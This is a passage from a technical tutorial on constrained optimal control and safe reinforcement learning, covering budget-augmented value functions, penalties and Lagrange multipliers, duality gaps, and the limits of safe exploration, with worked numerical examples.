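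With this gust, the fixed speed finishes slightly sooner, at 6.25 against 6.5 for the policy. The policy came from a model without gusts, so it moved too fast in the first half for the gust that came later. If gusts are common, the designer should include them in the dynamics, either as probabilities or as a worst case. The resulting policy would keep more of its budget for the second half.

A late push away from the target makes the controller slow down, because the energy budget binds and the arrival time is free. Under a fixed deadline, the same push would make it speed up. With both a deadline and a budget, the target may be unreachable. If the point also had to arrive by t = 4, then after the gust it would have 2 units of time and a budget of 0.5, so it could travel a distance of at most 1.

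### The price as a derivative

Where the budget binds in the least-time problem, the price is

λ = −∂V/∂z = x²/z².

At x = 2 and z = 1 this is 4. Raising the budget to 1.01 would reduce the time from 4 to about 3.96, a saving of 0.04.

The marginal value of the budget differs between states but stays constant along an undisturbed path. At speed z/x, the point uses z/x units of budget per unit of distance, so x and z shrink in proportion and x/z stays constant. Halfway through the calm run, at x = 1 and z = 0.5, the marginal value is still 4. This agrees with the previous section, where Pontryagin's conditions gave a constant costate for a budget that nothing else depends on.

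The gust moves the point to another path, where the multiplier on energy is (1.5/0.5)² = 9, because there is now less budget relative to the distance left. A controller that kept minimizing time plus 4 times energy would choose a speed of 0.5 at every position, since that minimizes 1/s + 4s. Like the old plan, it would run out of budget at x = 0.5. The correct multiplier after a disturbance therefore depends on the new state and budget.

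The link between costates and derivatives needs care where V isn't smooth. Vinter (1986) notes that people commonly take the costate to be the gradient of V, but that earlier proofs covered only restrictive cases. Vinter reports results for a much larger class of problems using a generalized gradient, which at a kink includes the slopes on either side and the values between them.

From x = z = 2, the point moves at full speed and its position and budget stay equal, so the whole path runs along the kink in V. Pontryagin's conditions hold on this path for any λ from 0 to 1, the same range as in the table, so a program that solves them may return any of these values. In *Sensitivity Relations for Optimal Control Problems with State Constraints*, Bettiol and Vinter study problems in which a path constraint may leave the costate undetermined in this way, and show that at least one choice of costate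 can be interpreted as a gradient.

### The junction

At the robot's last junction, the short road takes 2 minutes and uses 1 unit of budget, while the long road takes 5 minutes and uses none. The robot is equally likely to come from either of two starts. From one it reaches the junction with 1 unit left, and from the other with none.

A policy that observes only the junction has to treat both cases alike. If it must never exceed the limit, it always takes the long road, and every run from the junction lasts 5 minutes. If it chooses each road with equal probability, the average falls to 3.5 minutes, but in a quarter of all runs the robot takes the short road with no budget left and exceeds the limit.

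A policy that depends on the remaining budget takes the short road with 1 unit left and the long road with 0 left. It also averages 3.5 minutes, and no run exceeds the limit. A policy that depends on where the robot started would do equally well here, but the remaining budget is a more compact record because it includes only the part of the past that affects which roads are still allowed.

The random policy would satisfy the constraint in a CMDP. Let the full budget be d. When the robot reaches the junction, it has used d − 1 or d, with an average of d − 0.5. Taking the short road half the time adds 0.5 on average, which brings the expected total exactly to the cap. No policy can beat 3.5 minutes under this cap, so observing the budget changes only which runs use the short road and doesn't make the robot any faster.

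Sootla and colleagues argue that a policy based only on the physical state can be limiting even in a CMDP, because its actions don't account for the safety constraint. The junction supports this argument when the limit applies to every run, but when it applies to the average, the random policy achieves the best possible time without observing the budget. A designer who adds the budget to the state should therefore decide whether the limit applies to each run or to the average, because under an average limit the extra variable may bring little benefit.

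### When the budget can be left out

A controller doesn't need the remaining budget as an input if there is one known start and no disturbance, because the budget left at each time is known in advance and the plan already accounts for it. Kia's *Optimal Control* gives a formula of this kind for linear systems that must reach a fixed final state with the least energy. The controls depend only on the start and the target.

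With several possible starts, this no longer works, even without disturbances. A point at x = 1 may have started at x = 2 with a budget of either 2 or 1. Its best speed is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its current and starting positions are not enough to determine its best speed.

The policy also doesn't need to observe the remaining budget if other variables it observes determine that budget. Position determines the remaining fuel for the forward-moving train mentioned earlier, provided that every run starts from the same place with the same amount of fuel. If a machine gives off a fixed dose per minute, the elapsed time determines the remaining budget even if the rest of the machine's motion is random, so the policy has to observe the time.

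A policy doesn't need to depend on the budget when the budget is so large that the best unconstrained behaviour never exhausts it. In the least-time problem this is the region z ≥ |x|, where V doesn't depend on z. But a disturbance can push the system out of this region. With a budget of 1.2, the limit has no effect at x = 1, but if a gust pushes the system to x = 1.5, it has to slow to a speed of 0.8. A controller that doesn't take the budget as an input would not adjust to this change.

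In most other cases, omitting the budget means either more violations or more caution than necessary. This matters more when the remaining budget varies widely among runs that reach the same state, and when that variation greatly changes the best control. A later section covers experiments that removed the budget from the inputs of trained policies.

### Daryin and Kurzhanski's feedback law

The same equation applies to the linear system with wind that Daryin and Kurzhanski studied, but with a different objective. Their value function is the distance by which the system misses its target at time T, when the control makes this as small as possible and the wind makes it as large as possible. After a change of coordinates the dynamics are dx/dt = Bu + v and dz/dt = −‖u‖², and the equation is

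∂V/∂t + minᵤ maxᵥ {∇ₓV · (Bu + v) − ‖u‖² ∂V/∂z} = 0.

At the final time, V(T, x, z) is the distance from x to the set M(z) of acceptable final positions. The equation also needs a condition at z = 0. With no reserve left, the control must be zero, so only the wind moves the system, and V is the largest miss that the wind can cause from x.

The feedback law selects the permitted controls that minimize

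∇ₓV · Bu − ‖u‖² ∂V/∂z.

The first term is the effect of the control on the final miss. The second is the energy the control uses, weighted by −∂V/∂z. A larger reserve never makes the miss worse, so this weight is never negative. The expression is then convex in u, so any average of two minimizing controls also minimizes it.

We can write this law out for the moving point with no wind and a single target. With time τ left and a remaining budget z < τ, the point can cover a distance of at most √(zτ). If the target is further away than that, V = |x| − √(zτ), and the minimizing speed is √(z/τ) towards the target. Moving at this speed spends the remaining budget evenly until the deadline.

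Suppose again that the gust leaves the point at x = 1.5 with a budget of 0.5, and that the point must arrive within 2 units of time. The law gives a speed of 0.5 and the point ends at x = 0.5, the smallest miss possible. A value function that is infinite outside the feasible set couldn't distinguish between controls here, because they would all have the same infinite value. Under Daryin and Kurzhanski's law, a system that starts some distance outside the set from which it can ensure arrival is still guaranteed to end no further than that distance from the target.

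V is zero everywhere inside the feasible set, so its gradient is zero there and every permitted control minimizes the expression. Daryin and Kurzhanski illustrate this in a one-dimensional example by drawing arrows in all permitted directions at each interior point. The law restricts the control only at the edge of the set. A designer who also cares about time or comfort has to add a task cost to choose among the remaining controls, as in the least-time problem.

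Calculating V exactly is hard in general, but the law doesn't require it. Daryin and Kurzhanski use the feasible set alone to construct a second strategy that steers the system towards the set when it is outside. They prove that this strategy keeps a run that starts in the set inside it until the deadline. The designer can therefore compute the set with the backward construction from the section on feasibility, then derive the feedback from it.

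### Kinks, jumps and discontinuous policies

The derivation of the HJB equation assumed a smooth V, but V has kinks even in simple problems. In the least-time problem, it has one at z = |x|, where the limiting factor changes from the speed limit to the budget. Wind can also cause a kink, even when the final cost is smooth. Suppose the cost is the squared final position and the controller has no reserve left. If the wind can blow at up to 0.25 in either direction, the worst final cost is (|x| + 0.25τ)², which has a kink at x = 0 because the worst wind changes direction there.

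V can also jump as the budget changes. At the robot's junction, the least time falls from 5 minutes to 2 when the budget reaches 1 unit. With 0.99 units the robot still needs 5 minutes, the same as with none. The slope of V with respect to the budget is therefore zero on both sides of the jump, even though another 0.01 units would save 3 minutes. Kumar and Vladimirsky attribute such jumps partly to the controller's inability to move freely in the direction of the budget. Because the budget only falls, the controller can't make up a small shortfall the way it can correct a small error in position.

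*Feedback in State Constrained Optimal Control* (Clarke, Rifford and Stern, 2002) gives an example in which a path constraint has the same effect. The permitted set is two line segments, one running right from the corner (0, 0) and one running down from it. A moving point can only stand still or move down, and it should end as low as possible after one unit of time. It can reach a height of −1 from the corner, but if it starts anywhere else on the horizontal segment, however close to the corner, it has to stay at height 0 because moving down would take it out of the set.

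V has no derivative at kinks and jumps, so mathematicians use the concept of a viscosity solution to define what it means to solve the HJB equation there. This definition singles out the value function from the many other functions that satisfy the equation almost everywhere. Kumar and Vladimirsky use the version for discontinuous functions, and their numerical method approximates that solution.

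Policies can also be discontinuous. Suppose the point has to reach the nearer of two exits, at −1 and 1. The best policy moves right from x = 0.01 and left from x = −0.01. A continuous policy that did the same would have zero velocity somewhere in between, and a point that started there would never leave. Clarke and colleagues note that one can't expect a continuous policy to be optimal, or even nearly optimal, from every start, even in very simple problems without path constraints.

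If a policy is discontinuous, the differential equation for the motion may have no solution in the ordinary sense. Daryin and Kurzhanski address this by letting the policy return a set of controls. Clarke and colleagues instead define the motion by sampling, as a digital controller does. The controller reads the state, holds the resulting control for a short interval and then reads the state again, so the motion on each interval has an ordinary solution.

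Measurement errors remain a problem under sampling. A controller that misreads its position near x = 0 may keep turning back and forth between the two exits, and a robot that reads 1.01 units when it has 0.99 takes the short road and exceeds its limit. Clarke and colleagues construct a policy for path constraints that tolerates some error in the measured state. It comes within any chosen margin of the optimum and satisfies the constraint from every permitted starting state. The construction requires that the permitted set have no infinitely thin parts, and that some control lead inward from every point on its edge. The two line segments fail the first condition. A budget that no control can raise fails the second at z = 0, so the designer has to hold some of it back to allow for errors in reading it.

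## Replacing the constraint with a penalty or a price

Every budget adds a dimension to the value function, so many designers remove the constraint and add a charge to the objective instead. The charge can be a penalty for breaking the limit or a price on every unit of harm, including the units that the limit allows. Either way, the remaining problem has no safety constraint and involves only the physical state.

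### Quadratic and exact penalties

A point with dx/dt = u starts at 0 and should be at 1 after one second. With a quadratic penalty in place of the end condition, the objective is

½∫₀¹ u² dt + (ρ/2)(x(1) − 1)².

A constant speed reaches any given final position with the least effort, so let u = a throughout. The point then ends at a, and the objective is a²/2 + (ρ/2)(1 − a)². Its derivative is zero when a = ρ(1 − a). This gives a = ρ/(1 + ρ), and the point misses its target by

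1 − a = 1/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 9 it stops 0.1 short, and with ρ = 99 it stops 0.01 short. No finite ρ brings the miss to zero, because stopping slightly early saves effort in proportion to the miss, while the penalty grows only with the square of the miss.

The penalty ρ|x(1) − 1| instead has a kink at the target. Below a = 1, raising a slightly increases the effort term at rate a and reduces the penalty at rate ρ. If ρ is at least 1, raising a lowers the total all the way to a = 1, where the point hits the target exactly. If ρ is 0.8, the point stops at 0.8. The threshold of 1 is the size of the multiplier on the end condition, because reaching a distance d takes an effort of d²/2, which has a slope of 1 at d = 1. Optimization textbooks call this kind of penalty exact.

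The threshold changes with the state. With distance d and time τ left, the multiplier is d/τ, and the exact penalty gives a speed of d/τ or ρ, whichever is smaller. If ρ = 2 and a gust leaves the point 1 unit from the target with a quarter of a second left, the point moves at speed 2 and stops half a unit short.

An exact penalty for a budget is ρ times the amount used above it. The cart with a fuel cap of 2.5 had a multiplier of λ ≈ 5.56, so any ρ above 5.56 keeps it within the cap. With ρ = 5, it uses about 2.52. As the budget shrinks toward the minimum the task requires, the multiplier grows without bound, as the section on Pontryagin's conditions shows, so no fixed ρ is large enough for every budget.

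Setting the penalty very high can make training harder. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with step costs between 0 and 1 and a penalty of n for each step after the budget was exceeded. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. The number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems, although the differences were small.

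### A fixed price

In the least-time problem, the moving point uses energy at the rate u². Suppose the designer replaces the energy budget with a charge of λ = 4 per unit of energy. The best speed is then 0.5 everywhere, as the previous section showed. The table compares this policy with the fastest one that stays within a budget of 1.

| Start | Energy used at λ = 4 | Time at λ = 4 | Least time within the budget |
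|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| x = 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |

The correct price depends on the state and the budget. This price is correct from x = 2. From x = 3, where the correct price is 9, the point exceeds its budget by half. From x = 1, where the correct price is at most 1, the point takes twice as long as it needs to.

Every fixed price gives the best policy for some limit. If the policy that minimizes time plus 4 times energy uses an amount E, no policy that uses E or less can be faster, because its total would be lower. But for some limits, no price leads to the best permitted policy.

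### Three routes

A robot can choose among three routes. The slow route takes 10 minutes and exposes it to no radiation. The middle route takes 8 minutes and gives a dose of 1 unit, and the fast route takes 2 minutes and gives 2 units. If the dose limit is 1 unit, the middle route is the fastest one allowed.

At a price of λ per unit, the totals are 10, 8 + λ and 2 + 2λ. The middle route beats the slow route only if λ is below 2, and it beats the fast route only if λ is above 6, so it is not the best choice at any price. The fast route has the lowest total when λ is below 4, and the slow route does when λ is above 4. At exactly 4 they tie at 10, while the middle route comes to 12.

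A price λ on dose still gives a lower bound on the time of any permitted route. Such a route has a dose of at most 1, so the price adds at most λ to its total, and its time is at least the lowest total over all routes minus λ. This bound is highest at λ = 4, where it is 10 − 4 = 6 minutes. The best permitted route takes 8 minutes, and the difference of 2 minutes is the duality gap.

Choosing between the slow and fast routes by coin toss takes 6 minutes on average and gives an average dose of 1. This meets the limit only on average, since half the runs receive 2 units. A policy that takes the budget as an input can take the middle route every time when the budget is 1.

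The gap arises because the middle route is worse than an average of the other two. If it took 5 minutes instead of 8, any price between 3 and 5 would make it optimal. The moving point has no gap because its least time is a convex function of the budget. The average of the least times for two budgets is therefore never lower than the least time for the budget halfway between them.

### Why limits on averages behave better

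A CMDP limits the expected cost and allows random policies, so the coin toss is a legitimate solution. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this removes the gap in general, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

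Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The expected discounted total of any reward or cost is its average weighted by these shares, divided by 1 − γ, so the objective and the constraints are linear in the occupancy measure.

The set of possible occupancy measures is also convex. If one policy has a share of 0.2 in some state and action and another has 0.6, some policy has a share of 0.4 there and the average of their shares everywhere else. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different caps therefore gives a policy with the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. This makes the best reward a concave function of the cap, and if Slater's condition also holds, the duality gap is zero.

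A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1 and the largest possible difference is 2, so the network has to be very accurate for the bound to be useful.

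The duality gap can reappear when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

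### Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization

With no gap, a learner can search for the right price instead of handling the constraint directly. The search is over one number per constraint, and the function to minimize is convex. Lagrangian reinforcement learning alternates between two steps:

- improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using r − λc as the reward
- measure the average total cost C of the current policy and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − b)), where η is a step size.

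Suppose the cap b is 25 and η is 0.02. If the policy's average cost is 30, λ rises by 0.1, and if the average is 20, λ falls by 0.1.

The multiplier starts to rise only after the average cost has exceeded the cap, and it stays high for some time after the policy has improved, so the cost can swing above and below the cap. The multiplier's update uses only the accumulated error, while a PID controller also uses the current error and how fast it is changing. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats choosing the multiplier λ as a feedback control problem, with PID control as a special case, and develops a predictive controller for it. When Sootla and colleagues tried the PID version, training became more stable, but the final policies performed much like those of the plain Lagrangian method.

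Constrained policy optimization (CPO) (Achiam et al., 2017) applies the cap within each update instead. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the last one. CPO treats the expected reward and cost as linear over this small change, and looks for the largest gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the cap. This problem is convex, so it can be solved with multipliers. Because the estimates contain errors, a policy that CPO accepts may still be slightly over the cap.

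Both methods control an average over runs and starting states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuitable for a limit that must hold in every state, because it applies the same penalty everywhere. In a continuous state space, such a limit amounts to infinitely many constraints, and in theory each needs its own multiplier. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also imposes its constraint state by state and adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps.

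### When a price is the better choice

Suppose a company runs many copies of the moving point, half starting at x = 1 and half at x = 3, and must keep their average energy use to at most 1. The fixed price of 4 gives an average energy use of exactly 1 and an average time of 4. Giving each copy its own budget of 1 also meets the cap, but the average time is then (1 + 9)/2 = 5. No policy that meets the cap can have an average time below 4, because time plus 4 times energy averages at least 8, and the energy term averages at most 4.

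A price therefore suits a fleet's fuel bill or a factory's average emissions, where a saving in one run makes up for an excess in another, but not a dose limit that protects each worker. Here the copies that start at x = 3 use 1.5 units every time, so the excess always falls on the same runs.

Lagrangian training also needs fewer inputs. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their extra state enlarges the value function and policy, and that a Lagrangian method can need less data. In some of their tests, Lagrangian and CPO policies also performed the task better on average, though they regularly exceeded the limit.

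A strict enough limit on average total harm can also limit the share of bad runs. Since total harm is never negative, the share of runs in which it reaches d is at most the average divided by d. With d = 10, keeping the average below 0.1 keeps that share below 1%. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) uses an average constraint in this way to guarantee that a system stays in a safe set with a chosen probability up to a chosen time. Even for 95% safety over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the result assumes that some policy stays safe forever with a probability of about 99.98%.

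Another option is to train without the budget and enforce it when the policy runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the result. It also tightens this threshold in dense or changing traffic. Across four driving simulations, this reduced the average collision rate to 0.7%, from 8.2% for an ordinary policy with no safety training. The comparison doesn't show how much the runtime filter would reduce collisions for a Lagrangian policy.

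An even split of the budget can also block useful actions. A robot with 1 unit left and four steps to go would have a threshold of 0.25. It could not take a short road that uses 1 unit, even if it needed nothing for the other three steps.

### Giving the multiplier to the policy

Even with no duality gap, the right price may not determine the right policy. At λ = 4 the slow and fast routes tie, so the price alone doesn't establish that the robot should take each half the time.

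*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a monitoring task. From a base, an agent must go to one of two regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal and divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

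Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in the corresponding region. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the rewards don't identify the right policy.

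Ordinary Lagrangian training on this task keeps switching between bad policies. In one test of 400,000 rounds, a multiplier passed the switching level of 1 near round 382,000, but the policy changed only near round 390,000 because the agent had to relearn its behaviour. No stopping point would have given a good policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to make the multipliers λ an input to the policy. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for each of many sampled values of λ. In use, λ starts at zero. After every few steps, the program raises the multiplier of any requirement the agent has fallen short of and lowers the multiplier of any it has exceeded, but never below zero.

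Suppose the robot chooses among the three routes for many deliveries, with a limit of 1 unit on the average dose per delivery, and λ changes by the dose minus 1 after each delivery. The robot takes the fast route four times, which brings λ to 4. If it chooses the slow route in a tie, it then alternates between slow and fast. After 100 deliveries the total dose is 104, an average of 1.04, which approaches 1 as the deliveries continue.

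In this example, λ equals the excess dose so far, as long as it stays above zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues likewise describe the multiplier as a memory of past shortfalls. It therefore records much the same information as a remaining budget, but it is meant for a different kind of limit. The robot's first delivery already gives a dose of 2, which would violate a limit on a single run at the first step, and the early excess of 4 units is never offset.

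The theorem covers long-run averages. It assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that the rewards are bounded and that the measurements are unbiased. The average over an endless run then meets the requirements with probability 1, and the expected reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step can be from its requirement. A smaller step size η reduces this loss but makes λ adjust more slowly.

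In a larger test, an agent on a 10-by-10 square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The task had no other objective, so the test didn't measure whether meeting them reduces reward.

Sootla and colleagues argue that the multiplier is unnecessary because a program can track the accumulated cost directly. This seems right when the cap applies to each run, since the remaining budget shows how close the run is to a violation and the multiplier does not.

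### A reward for reaching a target in time

Some requirements are not running totals. A spacecraft has to reach its docking port at some time before a deadline without hitting anything on the way. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, turn such problems into a single reward and derive how large its parts must be. An episode ends when the system reaches the target, breaks the path constraint or runs out of time. The reward has four parts:

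- a bonus α for reaching the target
- a penalty κ for breaking the path constraint
- the running cost multiplied by a weight μ and subtracted
- a guidance reward that rises as the system approaches the target.

The main theorem sets the guidance to zero and requires κ > α and μτ < α, where τ is an upper bound on the total cost of some policy that meets all the constraints. A run that never reaches the target earns at most zero. A run that reaches it but breaks the path constraint earns at most α − κ, which is negative. The policy with total cost at most τ earns at least α − μτ, which is positive. The best policy is therefore the one with the lowest cost among those that meet the constraints.

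The bonus is all or nothing, so a near miss loses as much as a large one. In the one-second problem at the start of this section, reaching the target takes an effort of 0.5, so a fixed penalty above 0.5 for any miss would make the point land exactly on the target. But the reward is the same everywhere short of the target, so a learner that has never reached it gets no information about which way to go.

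Ni and colleagues handle this by training in stages. They first train a policy to reach the target in the shortest time, with some guidance and without the path constraint, then introduce the constraint gradually. The resulting policy gives them a value for τ and can already reach the target, so they can drop the guidance and train on the real cost.

They tested the method on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks within 25 steps while staying more than 0.3 apart. The shortest-time stages took 70 million training steps, and a final stage that minimized the number of moves took another 40 million. The final stage used α = 10, κ = 10.5 and μ = 0.12. Three agents can make at most 75 moves in 25 steps, so the total charge for moves is at most 9, and these weights satisfy the theorem's conditions whatever the exact value of τ.

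Changing the weights had the effects the theory suggests. Cutting κ to a tenth made the agents collide more often, and raising it tenfold made them keep their distance but take more moves. Raising μ tenfold made them fail more often to cover the landmarks, and cutting it to a tenth did not reduce the number of moves. In the shortest-time task, the method beat an earlier reward design on coverage, collisions and time. But the earlier design used different rules for ending an episode and no staged training, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

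The guidance weight in the shortest-time stages was 0.035, about 20 times what the theorem for those stages appears to allow. It still worked, apparently because the agents lost more by waiting than they gained. With the discount factor of 0.99, finishing one step later reduces their bonus by 1%, or 0.1, while a step spent waiting near the landmarks earns less than 0.1 in guidance. At a weight of 0.35, waiting earns more than 0.3 per step, so the agents gain by delaying. In the tests at that weight, they took longer and failed more often.

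The theorems apply only to systems without randomness, as Ni and colleagues state. Suppose a shortcut saves two moves but causes a collision in 1% of runs. The two moves are worth 0.24. A collision loses the bonus of 10 and adds a penalty of 10.5, so the expected loss is about 0.2, and the shortcut raises the expected reward. A higher κ would rule out this shortcut, but at any finite κ, a shortcut with a small enough risk of collision would still raise the expected reward.

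## What is lost when the model is unknown

Most of the methods so far use a formula f for how the system responds to each control. A learner without f has only records of the state x it was in, the control u it applied, the task cost L it incurred, the harm l it caused and the next state x'. Parts of the classical theory still work with only these records, but not the parts that guarantee safety in advance.

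### What carries over

The budget update z' = z − l depends only on the observed harm. A robot can subtract its dosimeter reading from its budget without knowing why a corridor is radioactive. If the dosimeter gives a reading only at the end of the shift, the robot doesn't know how much budget remains until then and has to assume the highest dose it could have received.

The Bellman equation on (x, z) also holds whether or not anyone knows f. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, applies it to observed transitions. It stores an estimate Q(x, z, u) of the lowest total cost after applying u, and after each transition it moves the estimate part of the way towards

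L + min over u' of Q(x', z − l, u').

Suppose the delivery robot is at the fork with 2 units of budget and takes the fast road, where its current estimate is 6 minutes. The road takes 2 minutes and uses 1 unit, and the estimate from the junction with 1 unit left is 2 minutes. The target is therefore 4 minutes, and moving the estimate halfway towards it gives 5 minutes.

The same trip can improve the estimates for other budgets, because the road's time and dose don't depend on the budget. For example, with a budget of 1 unit at the fork, the target is the 7 minutes calculated earlier. The value function must also cover different budgets, but the learner has no extra dynamics to discover.

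The backward computation of the feasible set does not work without a model. Each step requires knowing whether some control takes a state into the set already computed, and a learner knows this only for controls it has tried. Computing costates also requires the model, because the equation dp/dt = −∂H/∂x contains the derivatives of f. A learner can estimate these derivatives by starting from slightly different states and comparing the results, but each comparison requires another trial on the real system.

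Without a model, safety also can't be proved in advance, because a proof would have to cover states the system has never visited. A policy still in training may be unsafe even where a safe policy exists. Yang and colleagues give an emergency braking example in which a policy trained for 50 steps eventually violated the constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps satisfied it. They say the feasible region of a typical safe learning algorithm starts small and grows with training.

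This matters most when training happens on the real system. In the setting of *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the learner can choose where a run starts but can't end the run just before a violation, so each policy it tries has to be safe indefinitely.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a robot can reach its destination through a corridor that takes 5 minutes and is known to be harmless, or through a door that nobody has opened. The door leads either to a harmless shortcut that takes 2 minutes or to a room where the dose immediately exceeds the robot's whole budget. The robot can't tell which without opening the door.

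Let q be the probability that the robot ever opens the door in the harmless world. Until it opens the door, the robot receives the same observations in both worlds, so its learning algorithm makes each choice with the same probability in both. It therefore also opens the door with probability q in the harmful world, where doing so violates its limit. In the harmless world, it misses the shortcut with probability 1 − q.

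These two probabilities add up to 1 for any algorithm. If the robot must never violate the limit in either world, q has to be zero, and the robot takes the corridor forever even if the shortcut is harmless. More time and data don't help, because the robot collects the same data in both worlds until it opens the door.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version of this result for repeated decisions. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Every input is at distance T from the familiar case, where T is the number of rounds. Committing always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT in the other, where the constant L limits how fast the reward can change with distance.

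Suppose L = 1, T = 100 and the two worlds are equally likely. A learner that ever commits loses 99 in the harmful world, so its expected loss is at least 49.5. A learner that never commits misses a gain of 100 in the harmless world, so its expected loss is 50. In both cases, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Learning theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines a common form of this assumption, that the learner can get from every state to every other. The paper's negative results show that a learner's prospects are poor without it. Algorithms that rely on the assumption may also fail catastrophically in real environments where it doesn't hold, whereas an algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often fails only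 slightly.

### Prior knowledge as the price of safe exploration

To explore safely, a learner needs some information that it didn't get by taking the risk itself. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) state as a condition of their problem that learning without any violation is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions guaranteed to be safe.

A learner that knows a safe policy can fall back on it. Suppose the expected harm per run must not exceed 5, the safe policy causes 4 on average, and an untried policy can cause at most 14. The learner can use the untried policy in one run out of ten, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. Liaw and Plaut note that methods of this kind generally rely on two numbers, a bound on the violation in any one step and the amount by which the safe policy stays under the limit. Without the bound of 14, the learner couldn't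 justify using the untried policy in even one run in a thousand, because that run might cause enough harm to push the average above 5.

If the limit applies to each run, the experiments a robot can safely try depend on how much of its allowed dose is left. Suppose an unexplored corridor gives a dose of at most 2 units, and a known route home from anywhere it could lead adds at most 3. The robot can safely try the corridor only if it has at least 5 units left.

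Bounds on the dynamics or the constraint let the learner extend what it knows to actions it hasn't tried. In Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm, the learner keeps every candidate constraint that fits its readings so far and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. Suppose a motor heats up at a rate of f times its speed, this rate must not exceed 1, and f is between 1 and 2. Speeds up to 0.5 are safe for every possible f. If readings at a speed of 0.5 narrow f to between 1 and 1.25, the learner can go up to 0.8. Because the readings are noisy, the safety guarantee holds only with high probability.

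This works because a reading at one speed gives information about higher speeds. But the robot learns nothing about the door by walking along the corridor, so its set of safe actions never grows. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when safe actions reveal too little about the constraint, no safe algorithm can bring its average loss per round down to zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm relies on the bound L. Committing earns a positive reward in the familiar case, so if L = 2, committing at a distance of 0.1 can lose at most 0.2. The algorithm explores only where it can bound the damage in this way. It still makes mistakes, but no catastrophic ones, and its average loss per round shrinks to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. The number of rounds this takes can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

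A simulator can also supply the knowledge, as far as it matches the real system. Logged data let the learner benefit from risks someone else took, but if nobody in the log opened the door, the two-worlds argument still applies. A human mentor can supply the knowledge too, and the agent proposed in the 2020 paper on curiosity leaves exploration to its mentor. Liaw and Plaut object that a capable mentor may be costly or unavailable, especially as the number of deployed systems grows.

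### A car with uncertain brakes

The car from the section on feasibility travels towards a wall at v = 4 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by b m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 8 m if b = 1. If the designer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1, the car must allow 16 m, the stopping distance with the weakest possible brakes. If b is actually 1, the car allows 8 m more than it needs because the designer didn't know b.

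From 10 m away, a car with b = 1 can stop in time, but one with b = 0.5 would hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s even under full braking. No learning algorithm can guarantee safety from there, because it may be too late to stop by the time the algorithm has measured b.

From 20 m away, the car can safely measure b by braking fully, because it would stop short of the wall for every b in the range. Suppose it brakes for one second and its speed falls from 4 to 3.2 m/s, so b = 0.8. It has covered 3.6 m and is 16.4 m from the wall. At this speed it needs 6.4 m to stop, but without the measurement it would have to allow 10.2 m.

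The experiment works only if b stays the same. If the track is icy near the wall, the brakes may be weaker there than measured, so the designer has to include that possibility in the range from the start.

### Expected, high-probability and almost-sure limits

Randomness makes the type of limit matter more. Suppose each step of a 100-step run does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.01, whatever the controller does. The expected total is 1, so the run meets a limit of 1 on expected harm. The total exceeds 5 in about 0.05% of runs, so the run also meets a limit of 5 that must hold with 99.9% probability. But harm at every step is possible, though extremely unlikely, so a limit that must hold almost surely can be met only if it is at least 100. On an endless run, the total eventually exceeds any finite limit.

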